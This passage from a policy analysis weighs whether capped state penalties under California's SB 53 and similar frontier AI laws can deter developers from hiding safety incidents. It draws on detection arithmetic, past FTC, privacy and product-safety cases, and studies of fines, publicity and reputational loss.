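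### Auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to pay for a yearly independent audit. Unlike a watchdog, an auditor can ask to see internal logs and test results. Auditors are also supposed to look for failures, which employees are not.

A simple calculation shows how much this could add. If several channels work independently, the chance that at least one of them notices a violation is 1 minus the product of the chances that each misses it. Suppose that employees report 10 percent of hidden incidents, journalists discover 5 percent and victims trace 5 percent back to the developer. Together they notice

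1 − 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.19

or roughly the 0.2 in the table for an unreported incident. If an auditor also finds 60 percent of hidden incidents, this rises to about 0.68, and the penalty probability rises from 6 to 21 percent.

That estimate assumes that the attorney general learns what the auditor has found and that the auditor is willing to report bad news about a client. The auditor is less likely to be willing if the developer can switch firms the following year. A yearly audit may also come months after the incident, when logs are gone and staff have left. The channels are not fully independent either, because a company that frightens its employees into silence also makes an auditor's work harder.

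Some companies may have outside auditors sooner, because OpenAI and other developers promised independent audits and more internal oversight under the White House Accord of September 2026. Duball notes that the framework is nonbinding, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the participants still had to make their commitments more specific.

These auditors will also depend on the companies for payment and access. A developer that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the White House, but it would break the law only if it had also written the audit into its frontier AI framework. Because SB 53 lets California penalise developers that don't follow their own frameworks, a cautious developer has a reason to leave the audit out.

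### Lawyers, time and money

Attorney General Rob Bonta has shown he is willing to investigate AI companies. In September he called scrutiny of OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, and his department says it is monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

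The number of people who do this work is harder to estimate. California's complaint against OpenAI lists eight state lawyers below Attorney General Bonta, but they probably have other cases too. The state does not appear to have published a separate budget for enforcing SB 53. If each of the eight costs the state $300,000 a year and spends half their time on the case, their work on it costs $1.2 million a year, more than the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53.

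An attorney general's office with few lawyers has to choose its cases, even though it doesn't have to make a profit. A small penalty makes a case less attractive, so a low cap may reduce the chance that a firm is penalised as well as the amount it pays. Bonta's use of consumer-protection and nuisance law against OpenAI fits this reasoning, since those laws let him seek an injunction and the surrender of profits.

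On the other hand, one investigation can expose several kinds of violation. Polinsky and Shavell compare this to a police officer who, while watching for speeding drivers, sees someone litter. If OpenAI gives the state more than the limited information it has allegedly provided so far, the subpoenas over the Hugging Face attack could also turn up broken framework promises. The lawyers would then need little extra time to add an SB 53 claim.

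California had announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. When asked about the Midas Project's February complaint, the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

This record is only weak evidence that the penalty probability is low. The Midas Project's complaints concern four releases. Even if all four broke the law and the state had finished with all four cases, a 25 percent chance of a penalty for each violation would still produce no penalties 32 percent of the time (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). It would take 11 independent violations to bring that figure below 5 percent. Investigations also take time, and three of the four releases date from June or later.

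### Whether reporting is cheaper than silence

Detection matters less if violators report themselves. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 how a state can encourage self-reporting, and Polinsky and Shavell summarise the result. A risk-neutral company that stays silent about a violation expects to pay p × F, the probability of being penalised multiplied by the fine. If the state charges slightly less than this to companies that confess, confessing is cheaper.

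If a company has about a 17 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, staying silent about a violation costs it $168,000 on average, so a certain penalty of $160,000 for confessing would be low enough to make it confess. Deterrence barely changes, because the company expects to pay almost the same amount either way. The state saves the cost of finding and proving the violation, and early notice can help limit the damage, as it does after an oil spill.

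None of the three state penalty clauses guarantees a lower penalty for a company that reports its own violation. A court can take severity into account, and a judge may be more lenient with a company that came forward, but the company cannot know this in advance. Incident reports are a partial exception, because losing control of a model is not in itself a violation. A company that reports such a loss has no violation to confess unless it also broke its framework.

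The next table compares the costs of reporting and silence, using the 6 percent penalty probability for an unreported incident. Expected losses from a leak are $500,000, as in the earlier estimate. In the last row, the incident happened because the company broke its own framework. The table assumes a 60 percent chance that the state penalises this breach if the company reports the incident. It also assumes that a company caught staying silent pays $1 million for the breach and another $1 million for failing to report.

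| Situation | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|
| The facts would not hurt the company | Almost nothing | $62,000 |
| The facts could leak and cost it sales | $500,000 | $62,000 |
| The facts could leak and show that it broke its framework | $1.1 million | $123,000 |

Reporting is cheaper only in the first row. Even if the state forgave the breach of the framework, reporting would still cost $500,000 in the last row, about four times as much as silence. A penalty discount of the kind Kaplow and Shavell describe works only when reporting costs the company little beyond the penalty. Otherwise the state has to make silence more expensive. In the second row, this would require a penalty of more than about $8 million or a penalty probability above 50 percent. Stronger confidentiality would also help, by reducing the expected loss from a leak and so making reporting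 cheaper.

A cover-up could also cost the company far more than the penalty. If the reaction of customers, investors and employees would cost it an extra $8 million, reporting would be cheaper in the second row even under the present cap. That is a small sum for a company with revenue of $10 billion a quarter, so a prudent developer may well report a serious incident, although a manager who is confident that nobody will find out has less reason to do so.

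### What California needs in order to check companies' claims

SB 53 follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and public bodies check the evidence. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting this approach into practice.

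The Carnegie guide recommends that California get better at evaluating models and assessing companies' claims, and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also advises the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. More evaluators would help the state prove its cases, and better incident reporting would help it notice violations. The guide leaves open how detailed frameworks should be. More precise frameworks would make disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex easier to decide, because a court could compare a stated threshold with a test result.

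ARI's criticism fits the current law more closely than the more hopeful view of Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who say the approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. The state can receive reports and investigate suspected violations, but legislators removed the independent audits that would have checked compliance routinely. According to the California Assembly, legislators also removed the attorney general's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers. A state technology department will instead send the legislature yearly recommendations.

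California will also need people who understand frontier models well enough to question a developer's tests, and the developers want to hire the same people. One of the Carnegie guide's writers has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, another now works at Anthropic, and a member of the guide's advisory group is at OpenAI.

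## Checking the estimate against agency enforcement in privacy and product safety

Privacy and product-safety agencies have penalised large companies for decades, and their cases provide a rough check on the estimates so far. The table lists six of these cases, in which a public body imposed, negotiated or won the penalty. The delay is measured from the day the press exposed the conduct or the company began a recall, except for Disney, where it is measured from the start of the state's investigation. The last column compares the penalty with the company's revenue in the previous year.

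| Case | Legal maximum | Penalty | Delay | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | $16,000 per violation | $22.5 million | 6 months | 0.06% |
| General Motors, 2014 | $35 million in total | $35 million | 3 months | 0.02% |
| Facebook, 2019 | $42,530 per violation | $5 billion | 16 months | 9% |
| Fitbit (owned by Google), 2025 | About $17 million in total | $12.25 million | Almost 3 years | 0.004% of Alphabet's |
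| Disney, 2026 | About $8,000 per intentional violation | $2.75 million | 2 years | 0.003% |
| Meta in New Mexico, 2026 | $5,000 per violation | $25 billion, appeal expected | 8½ years | 12% |

Only General Motors paid the maximum the law allowed. In four of the cases the law, like the frontier AI laws, limited the penalty per violation but not the total.

### First offences at the Federal Trade Commission

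The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, brought the Google and Facebook cases. It usually relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which carries no civil penalty for a first violation. Instead, the FTC gets the company to accept an order and can seek a penalty if the company breaks it. The Justice Department files the penalty suit (Chopra, 2019, *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*). Some narrower laws, such as the one on children's online privacy, allow penalties for a first violation.

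F in the deterrence condition is therefore zero for most first offences. Until 2021 the FTC could at least ask a federal court to make a company refund customers or give up its gains. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, which held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, the provision the agency had relied on, authorises neither remedy (summarised in Slaughter (2022), *Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter Joined by Chair Lina M. Khan*). A company that deceives its users for the first time can now often keep what it earned.

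The FTC can still seek money under Section 19, but its commissioners have disagreed about how far that provision reaches. Kelley Drye's *Pushing the Boundaries of Existing Authority* describes a settlement over DreamCloud mattresses in which two commissioners dissented, arguing that the payment exceeded any injury to customers and was therefore a penalty the agency had no authority to collect. The three frontier AI laws are stricter because an attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation.

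### Google's tracking cookies

Google was already under an FTC privacy order when it told users of Apple's Safari browser that it would not place tracking cookies on their computers or show them targeted ads. The FTC alleged that this was false. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Approves $22.5 Million Consent Decree to Settle Charges*, *The Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice in February 2012. That August, Google agreed to pay $22.5 million and disable the cookies.

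This case allows an unusually direct test of the formula because the FTC estimated the gain. Chopra cites a court filing that put it at no more than $4 million. A company expecting a $22.5 million penalty would comply if it thought its chance of being penalized was above 18 percent (4 ÷ 22.5). The penalty equaled only about five hours of Google's 2011 revenue, which was about $38 billion, but it may have been large enough to deter this particular violation.

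However, the FTC gave its estimate while defending the settlement against a consumer group that considered it inadequate, so it had a reason to keep the figure low. If the true gain was $10 million, the probability of a penalty would have had to exceed 44 percent to deter Google. In 2019 Google paid $170 million to settle allegations that YouTube had illegally collected children's data, but this is weak evidence that the 2012 penalty failed, because the case involved a different product and a different law.

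### Facebook and the order of 2012

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of eight kinds of deception. The company had made public some information users had marked as private, such as their lists of friends. It had also said that outside apps would receive only the data they needed, but they could access nearly all of a user's personal data. Facebook settled without paying a penalty. The order, finalised in August 2012, banned misrepresentations about privacy and required a privacy programme and an independent assessment every two years.

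Four months later, according to the FTC (2019), Facebook removed from its main privacy page a notice that apps used by a person's friends could also receive that person's data, but the sharing continued. In 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop giving developers data about the friends of app users, but privately told existing developers they had another year. The FTC alleges that some sharing went on until at least June 2018. Facebook also allegedly enforced its rules on developers more or less strictly depending on how much money it made from them, misled tens of millions of users about facial recognition, and used phone numbers collected for security to target advertising.

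The independent assessments did not stop these practices. Chopra points out that PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accounting firm Facebook hired as assessor, was reviewing Facebook's privacy programme while the violations took place. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had harvested data from millions of users. Illinois's yearly audit of AI developers could fail in the same way. The earlier calculation assumed that an auditor would find 60 percent of hidden incidents, which may be far too optimistic when the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

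In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere in the world. The legal maximum did not constrain this figure, since at $42,530 per violation, about 118,000 violations were enough to reach it. FTC Commissioner Rohit Chopra wrote that the deception had affected tens of millions of Americans. The FTC's willingness to settle limited the penalty, so raising a cap does not by itself ensure that a company will pay more.

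The penalty also came about six and a half years after Facebook removed the notice, and that delay weakened its deterrent effect. If a company discounts future costs by 10 percent a year, a $5 billion penalty that far in the future is equivalent to about $2.7 billion paid immediately. At the same rate, a $1 million penalty imposed four years after an AI safety violation would be equivalent to about $680,000.

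Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty amount leaked, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine we should have taken Facebook to court*. Facebook had told investors that April to expect a penalty of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the share price already reflected much of the cost, and the leak removed the fear of something worse. The rise shows that investors considered the settlement better than the alternatives. Critics often treat it as proof that the penalty was too small, but it does not show that the violations had been profitable.

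The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Slaughter, one of the dissenters, thought it would not deter Facebook and wanted to sue both the company and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Chopra, the other, objected that the majority had set the penalty without analysing what Facebook gained. He believed the gain alone was probably well above $5 billion, although he did not publish a calculation either. If the gain was exactly $5 billion, the penalty would have cancelled it only if enforcement were certain. With a 25 percent chance of being penalised, deterrence would have required a penalty of more than $20 billion.

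Chopra also criticised the legal protection Facebook received in return. The settlement released the company from all violations of the 2012 order, including any the FTC had not discovered, and protected its officers and directors even though the majority cited no sworn testimony from them. Such a release rewards a company for keeping quiet during an investigation. The majority could answer that a trial was also risky, and Chopra accepted that the outcome of litigation is uncertain.

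The settlement did impose duties that a fine alone could not. Facebook had to create a board privacy committee and review the risks of every new product. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter and faced personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification. But Chopra thought these duties mostly required paperwork and left the company to judge how much privacy was enough. He compared this to asking carmakers to list the pros and cons of seat belts instead of requiring them to install seat belts. The same objection applies to frontier AI frameworks.

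In 2023 the FTC proposed amending the order to put tighter restrictions on Facebook, by then called Meta, partly because of glitches that it believed had violated children's privacy law (MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*). Meta argued that only a federal court could change the settlement. The agency rejected this argument in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025), but an appeals court revived Meta's challenge a few months later. In 2026, about three years after the proposal, Meta's lawyer was still telling a judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, had jurisdiction (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

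### State claims over the same scandal

States were also slow to collect. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $459.3 million to 46 states and two territories over Cambridge Analytica, more than eight years after the scandal broke. That averages less than $10 million for each state or territory. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, notes that these states, too, gave up claims based on facts that nobody yet knows.

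New Mexico sued on its own in 2021 and went to trial. In September 2026, a jury found that 26 statements by Meta and its leaders had misled people about privacy, hate speech and other matters. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) report in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that jurors counted violations by multiplying the number of statements by their potential audience in the state. This produced about 43.9 million violations in a state of 2.1 million people. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was $219.5 billion.

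The judge reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion (Hendricks 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). Interest of 15 percent a year will add about $10 million a day while Meta appeals, so delay no longer helps the company unless it wins.

Meta has good arguments on appeal. The state did not prove that any particular person saw the statements or relied on them, and law professor Peter Ormerod considers this the judgment's weakest point. Eric Goldman, another law professor, questioned how many times the same company can deceive one person. Meta can also invoke the constitutional limits on excessive fines. But even the $3.45 billion it proposed is more than seven times the total that the 46 states and two territories accepted.

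The judgment is evidence that a court may count people instead of incidents in a case against an AI developer. The earlier calculation put the probability of this at 10 percent. But the judgment is one trial court's decision under one state's law, and it concerns statements to the public, not incidents hidden from a regulator.

### California's privacy penalties

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) is the closest match to small public penalties on large firms. Consumers can sue over some data breaches, but only public bodies can enforce the act's other rules. The maximum penalty was originally $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 for an intentional one, and the state now adjusts both amounts for inflation.

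The attorney general's first settlement came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million. The state alleged that Sephora had sold customers' data without telling them and ignored their requests to opt out. The health website Healthline paid $1.55 million in July 2025. Disney's $2.75 million settlement in February 2026, a record for the act at the time, equaled about 15 minutes of the company's revenue. It resolved claims that Disney had not applied opt-outs to all of a customer's devices and streaming services.

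A separate body, the California Privacy Protection Agency, fined Honda $632,500 in March 2025 and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million that September. The agency calculated $382,500 of Honda's fine by charging $2,500 for each of the 153 consumers whose privacy requests it counted as mishandled.

These sums are close to the caps in the frontier AI laws, although the act sets no limit on the total. Disney's payment equals the penalty for only 1,100 violations at $2,500 each, far fewer than the number of customers it has in California. The attorney general may have had trouble proving more violations, or may have preferred a quick agreement on better opt-outs. Either way, the state may not seek penalties for every violation the law allows it to count.

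Whether the penalties deter depends on how much a company earns by ignoring each opt-out request. Suppose it ignores requests from 500,000 Californians and earns an extra $10 from each, for a total of $5 million. With a 25 percent chance of being penalized, the penalty would have to exceed $20 million to make the violation unprofitable. If the company earns only 50 cents from each, it would break even at a penalty of $1 million.

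A warning alone sometimes gets businesses to comply. Until 2023 the attorney general had to give businesses 30 days to correct a violation before suing. In a review of its first year of enforcement, the office reported that 75 percent of the businesses it notified made the correction within 30 days. This supports the trade associations' request for a similar right under SB 53, although the notified businesses had been breaking the law until the state wrote to them.

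### General Motors and a true cap

In product safety, some laws limit the total penalty as well as the amount per violation. General Motors fitted millions of cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some employees knew of the problem for about a decade before the company began a recall in February 2014 that eventually covered 2.6 million vehicles. Carmakers must report a safety defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration within five working days of identifying it.

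In May 2014 General Motors admitted reporting too late and paid $35 million, the most the agency could impose for a related series of violations. The company earned that much in revenue in about two hours. The law allowed up to $7,000 per violation, so 5,000 violations at that rate reached the ceiling. If the agency could have counted each recalled car as a separate violation, with no ceiling, the maximum would have been $18.2 billion.

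Whether the $35 million cap was too low depends on which decision it had to deter. At a congressional hearing, a lawmaker put the extra cost of a better switch at 57 cents per car, or about $1.5 million for 2.6 million cars. The cap was high enough to deter General Motors from saving that money if the company expected the regulator to catch it. But once the cars were on the road, the company could avoid or postpone a recall by staying silent. If a recall costs $100 per car, that saved up to $260 million, far more than the maximum penalty. An AI developer's incentives may change similarly after release, since fixing a weakness beforehand can be cheap and withdrawing a model that customers already use can be very expensive.

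General Motors faced far larger costs from outside the safety agency. In September 2015 it agreed to pay $900 million to resolve federal criminal charges of concealing the defect and wire fraud. Its compensation fund paid about $595 million for 124 deaths and 275 injuries. The civil penalty was about 2 percent of the combined total of all three payments. The company dismissed 15 employees and recalled about 30 million vehicles worldwide in 2014, many for unrelated defects. The maximum civil penalty can hardly explain such a large change, because prosecutors, injured customers and Congress were all pursuing the company too.

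Congress tripled the ceiling to $105 million in December 2015, but that is still only about six hours of General Motors' revenue and much less than the assumed cost of the recall.

### Penalties for unsafe consumer products

Companies that sell household products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a dangerous defect within 24 hours of learning of it. This duty resembles incident reporting for frontier models, because the company usually hears of the danger before the government does. In 2008 Congress set the maximum penalty at $100,000 per violation and $15 million for a related series. Adjusted for inflation, these limits have been $120,000 and $17.15 million since 2022.

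Peloton, which makes exercise equipment, paid $19 million in 2023, about 0.5 percent of its yearly revenue, over a treadmill that had pulled people, pets and objects underneath it and killed a child. The total could exceed the ceiling for one series of violations because the company had reported the defect late and also distributed recalled treadmills. Fitbit, which belongs to Google, paid $12.25 million in January 2025 for reporting too late that batteries in one of its smartwatches could overheat and burn people. Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in that much in less than 20 minutes. The same ceiling can therefore allow a penalty that matters to a medium-sized company but is negligible for a giant one.

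As with General Motors, prosecutors brought criminal cases when the civil limit was too low. The appliance maker Gree paid a $15.45 million civil penalty in 2016 over dehumidifiers that could catch fire. In 2021 it agreed to pay $91 million to resolve criminal charges, and in 2023 a jury convicted two executives of failing to report the danger. The state frontier AI laws create no crimes of this kind. Federal prosecutors could still charge a developer with fraud, but they would have to prove that it intended to deceive.

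### The case for agency enforcement

The best argument for leaving enforcement to public bodies is that they can negotiate changes a court might never order. In August 2026, days into a trial, Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories more than $17 billion over harm to children. It also accepted a two-hour daily limit for young users, a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m., and checks by an independent auditor.

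Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser, who led the state's part in the case, called the relief "well beyond what any court has ordered or is likely to order" in *Attorney General Weiser announces historic settlement with Meta Platforms* (2026). He was praising his own settlement, which still needed a judge's approval, but its terms are unusually detailed. If Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube accept comparable terms, the daily limit falls to one hour on each platform. Such a deal can reduce the competitive disadvantage of safety measures, a concern Anthropic raised in its letter on SB 53. But families and school districts were suing Meta at the same time, so the states' bargaining power did not come from public enforcement alone.

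An agency can also choose the cases that matter most and learn from each one. A single office is likely to be more consistent than many private plaintiffs in deciding when a company has violated a vague promise in its frontier AI framework. It also has less reason to bring a weak case for a quick settlement, since its lawyers don't keep a share. That restraint benefits developers, and it also benefits the public if fear of weak lawsuits would otherwise lead companies to publish less about their models.

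These advantages depend on who runs the agency. The FTC approved the Facebook settlement by a single vote, and a different majority might have gone to trial. The agency has since lost some of its independence in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's removal of Commissioner Slaughter. The American Antitrust Institute's *Rapporteurs Report The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) covers a conference where speakers discussed how to preserve the agency's independence and public confidence in it. State attorneys general answer to voters instead of the president, but a new one can abandon a predecessor's priorities. If only agencies can enforce the law, nobody else can continue the work they drop.

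### Violations that never happened

All these cases involve companies that were caught breaking the law or accused of it. They can show that a penalty failed to deter one company, but not how many others it did deter, because companies that comply leave no court record. Facebook's conduct after 2012 shows that an order backed by large potential penalties did not deter one very profitable company, but others may have read the same order and corrected their privacy settings.

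Suppose 100 companies consider hiding a defect, a penalty deters 90 of them, and the agency catches two of the ten that go ahead. The public sees two companies that paid a small sum and perhaps still made a profit. It would see the same thing if only ten companies had considered hiding a defect and the penalty had deterred none. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how similar companies behaved when the threat of a penalty was weaker or absent.

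## What studies find about inspections, fines, publicity and orders

Most of the good evidence on how enforcement changes company behaviour comes from environmental and workplace regulation. Regulators in these fields oversee thousands of similar sites, so researchers can use their records to compare companies that have just seen a regulator act with companies that have not.

### Fines on paper mills

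Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied 217 large US pulp and paper mills. Each mill had to report its discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so regulators could detect violations without an inspection. Between 1988 and 1996 the mills recorded 423 violations, for which regulators imposed only 24 fines. The fines averaged $48,000 each, or about $2,700 per violation when spread across all 423.

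Shimshack and Ward compared how often mills broke their limits in the year after their regulator fined any mill in the state with how often they did at other times. They adjusted for differences between states, years and individual mills. In the year after a fine, the violation rate fell by about two-thirds across the state, and other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill. In the second year the reduction was only about 27 percent, and that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. One more inspection also reduced violations, but by much less than one more fine.

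Their explanation is that mills do not know how strict their regulator is, so they learn from what happens to neighbouring mills. In the deterrence condition, a single fine raises every mill's estimate of the probability of a penalty.

The main weakness is that regulators choose when to fine. If a state fines a mill after an unusually bad year, violations might have fallen the next year anyway. If the state becomes stricter in several ways at once, the estimated effect of the fine includes the effects of the other changes. Because only eight authorities imposed the 24 fines, a few unusual cases could change the result. Mills that feared a fine might also have reported less honestly, but Shimshack and Ward found no sign that they reported significantly more violations when an inspector was present.

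The study also cannot settle whether a large fine deters more than a small one. Shimshack and Ward tested the size of fines, but there were so few fines that most of the variation was between states that had recently fined someone and states that had not.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, inspects less than 1 percent of workplaces a year. In 2009 it began sending press releases to local newspapers and trade publications whenever the penalties from an inspection passed $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others.

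Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used OSHA's penalty cutoff for publicity as a natural experiment. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA publicised only the first. Any later difference between their neighbours is therefore likely to come from the publicity. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers had little reason to bargain for a penalty just below it.

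After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within about three miles. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), also reports fewer inspections triggered by serious accidents, which suggests that employers made the work safer rather than just improving their records. By comparison, an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by at most 48 percent.

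Johnson's most quoted finding is that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. The 210 figure is less certain than the 73 percent figure. It was 40 or more in the 2017 draft, and Johnson said in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that the calculation rests on several assumptions, such as how many similar workplaces nearby OSHA inspects. The study also measures only the effect of publicizing penalties close to the cutoff, so it cannot show what effect news of a multimillion-dollar penalty would have.

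The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) also stresses that employers made no improvement where unions were weak. The most likely reason is that workers elsewhere used the news to demand safer conditions, and employers acted early to avoid such demands. AI engineers rarely belong to unions, but their skills are scarce and competitors want to hire them, so they may have similar leverage. However, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees in autumn 2026, which suggests that a large developer does not always fear its staff's reaction.

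Publicity may also add less in AI. A poultry plant's neighbours would probably never hear about its violations without a press release, whereas newspapers already cover the large AI developers every day. The Midas Project's accusations against OpenAI reached the national press without any help from the state. Readers would still learn from an official penalty that the state had proved the violation or that the company had settled.

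### Penalties that escalate

In 2011 someone closed the wrong valve at a large Texas oil refinery, causing a leak of benzene and other pollutants. Regulators classed the refinery as a high priority violator, a status that brings more scrutiny and higher fines. When it had another small leak the next year, they doubled the fine. The refinery left the category in 2013 after investing twice in pollution control.

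*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates that if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped treating repeat violators of the Clean Air Act more harshly but collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent. To keep the damage constant without escalation, the agency would need to raise fines by 519 percent. Escalation reduces the total fines needed because a plant that fixes its problem early avoids the high fines.

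These figures come from a model because nobody has observed the United States without escalation. Blundell and colleagues fitted the model to more than 2.5 million quarterly records of industrial plants over seven years, using each plant's decisions to estimate how burdensome it found investments, inspections and fines. Such results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In a 2019 draft, they put the extra pollution damage at 267 percent. In both versions, escalation is valuable, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

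New York and Illinois also escalate, by tripling the cap after a first violation, while California does not. But their penalty clauses raise only the amount, whereas the EPA also inspects repeat violators more often. That difference matters because a developer faces the higher cap only if the state catches it more than once. If a developer hides five incidents and the state has a 6 percent chance of penalising each one, as in the earlier table, the chance that it pays at least two penalties is about 3 percent.

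### Larger fines and more frequent fines

Traffic offences offer a better test of whether the size of a fine matters. *The Response of Criminals and Noncriminals to Fines* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2004) used data from a series of experiments in Israel and San Francisco and found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine rose. Younger drivers and those with older cars responded most. People with older cars probably have less money on average, so the result fits the idea that a fixed fine deters the rich less. However, a driver decides alone, within seconds, and pays the fine personally, while a developer's managers have weeks to decide and pay with the company's money.

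In laboratory experiments described by the American Technion Society, participants could earn more by reporting false results. Frequent checks with small fines reduced cheating much more than rare checks with large fines. These results suggest that people do not behave as Becker's theory predicts. The theory treats a small, likely fine and a large, unlikely one as equivalent if the expected penalty is the same.

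This supports spending money on detection, even under a low cap. But the participants made the same choice many times and could learn from being caught, whereas a developer releases only a few major models a year. Its lawyers are also more likely than laboratory volunteers to consider a rare, large penalty in advance.

A fine also deters less if the company can pass the cost on to others. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024) links power companies' violations to higher electricity prices for consumers, with no change in the companies' operating income. Competition eased some of the burden on consumers. AI developers compete more directly than most power companies do, so they would find it harder to raise prices to pay a large penalty. But a $1 million penalty is so small compared with their revenue that they would not need to.

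### Inspections combined with other measures

In *What Works?* (2016), Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues pooled 80 results from 58 studies of how to deter corporate crime. They sorted the measures into laws, punishments, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Among the single measures, only regulatory policy had a significant effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study. Combinations consistently deterred both companies and individuals.

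In the paper-mill study, mills reported their pollution monthly, and regulators had to inspect each one at least once a year. The fines might have achieved much less without this monitoring, which may explain why the study seems to contradict the weak result for punishment. California has fines but no routine inspections.

An average over such different offences can hide large differences between them, and Schell-Busey and colleagues complain that researchers do not define corporate crime consistently. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which rates research reviews, has low confidence in the Schell-Busey review but high confidence in an earlier version, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014). The review is therefore better used as a reason to doubt that fines work well alone than as a measure of how well any one policy works.

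### How much reputation a violator loses

The deterrence condition should include any other losses a company suffers when the state catches it, such as lost reputation. Economists usually estimate this loss by measuring how far the company's market value falls when news of its misconduct breaks, then subtracting the fines, damages and clean-up costs that investors could expect. If the value falls by $100 million and these costs come to $30 million, they attribute the other $70 million to reputation.

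For each dollar by which an American company inflates its market value with false accounts, it loses on average that dollar plus another $3.08 when the fraud is revealed. Legal penalties account for only 36 cents of the extra loss, and lost reputation accounts for $2.71. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2011), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, found a similar pattern in Britain, where the fall in a company's share price was on average almost nine times the penalty.

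For pollution, the reputational loss is close to zero. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that violators' market value fell by about as much as their legal penalties, which leaves almost nothing to attribute to reputation. According to Mirova's summary for investors, which has the same title, they studied 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 but knew the fine in only 148. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis, confirmed the result, and found no significant reputational loss in more recent cases either. They also found that average penalties had risen but had shrunk relative to the companies' market value. A fixed $1 million cap will also shrink relative to AI developers' market value as they grow.

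The usual explanation is that people punish a company only if they do business with it. Investors who discover that a company lied to them will pay less for its shares, and cheated customers will go elsewhere. People who live downstream of a factory may be just as angry, but they have no business or investment to withdraw. Armour and colleagues tested this by comparing misconduct that hurt a company's customers or investors with misconduct that hurt outsiders. Only the first kind damaged the company's reputation. When a company had harmed outsiders, its share price, if anything, rose slightly after the fine. In a column for VoxEU, they concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to outsiders.

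### Which pattern AI safety violations would follow

The frontier AI laws mainly protect outsiders. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern. OpenAI disclosed it in July 2026, and its revenue still rose by almost half that quarter. This is weak evidence, because revenue might have grown faster without the attack, but customers clearly did not leave in large numbers.

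Some violations would also hurt people who deal with the developer. A business that runs the developer's agents on its own systems would have good reason to leave if it learned that the developer had hidden a loss of control. Investors would have a similar reason if the developer concealed a serious incident while selling them shares, which would resemble financial fraud much more than pollution. The expected loss of reputation is therefore probably highest for false statements to customers or investors, and lowest for skipped tests and unsent confidential reports.

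A small loss of reputation can matter more than the capped penalty. In the example of a model released four weeks early, the developer gains $40 million and has a 25 percent chance of paying a $1 million penalty. To deter the developer, the other losses it would suffer if penalized would have to exceed $159 million. That is about 0.011 percent of the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic is aiming for.

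The method these studies use cannot detect a loss that small, because a large company's share price can easily move by 1 percent on an ordinary day. The finding that polluters suffer no significant reputational loss therefore does not rule out a loss of $159 million or more for a very large developer. It means only that a state cannot count on such a loss when it sets a penalty.

### Orders and personal liability

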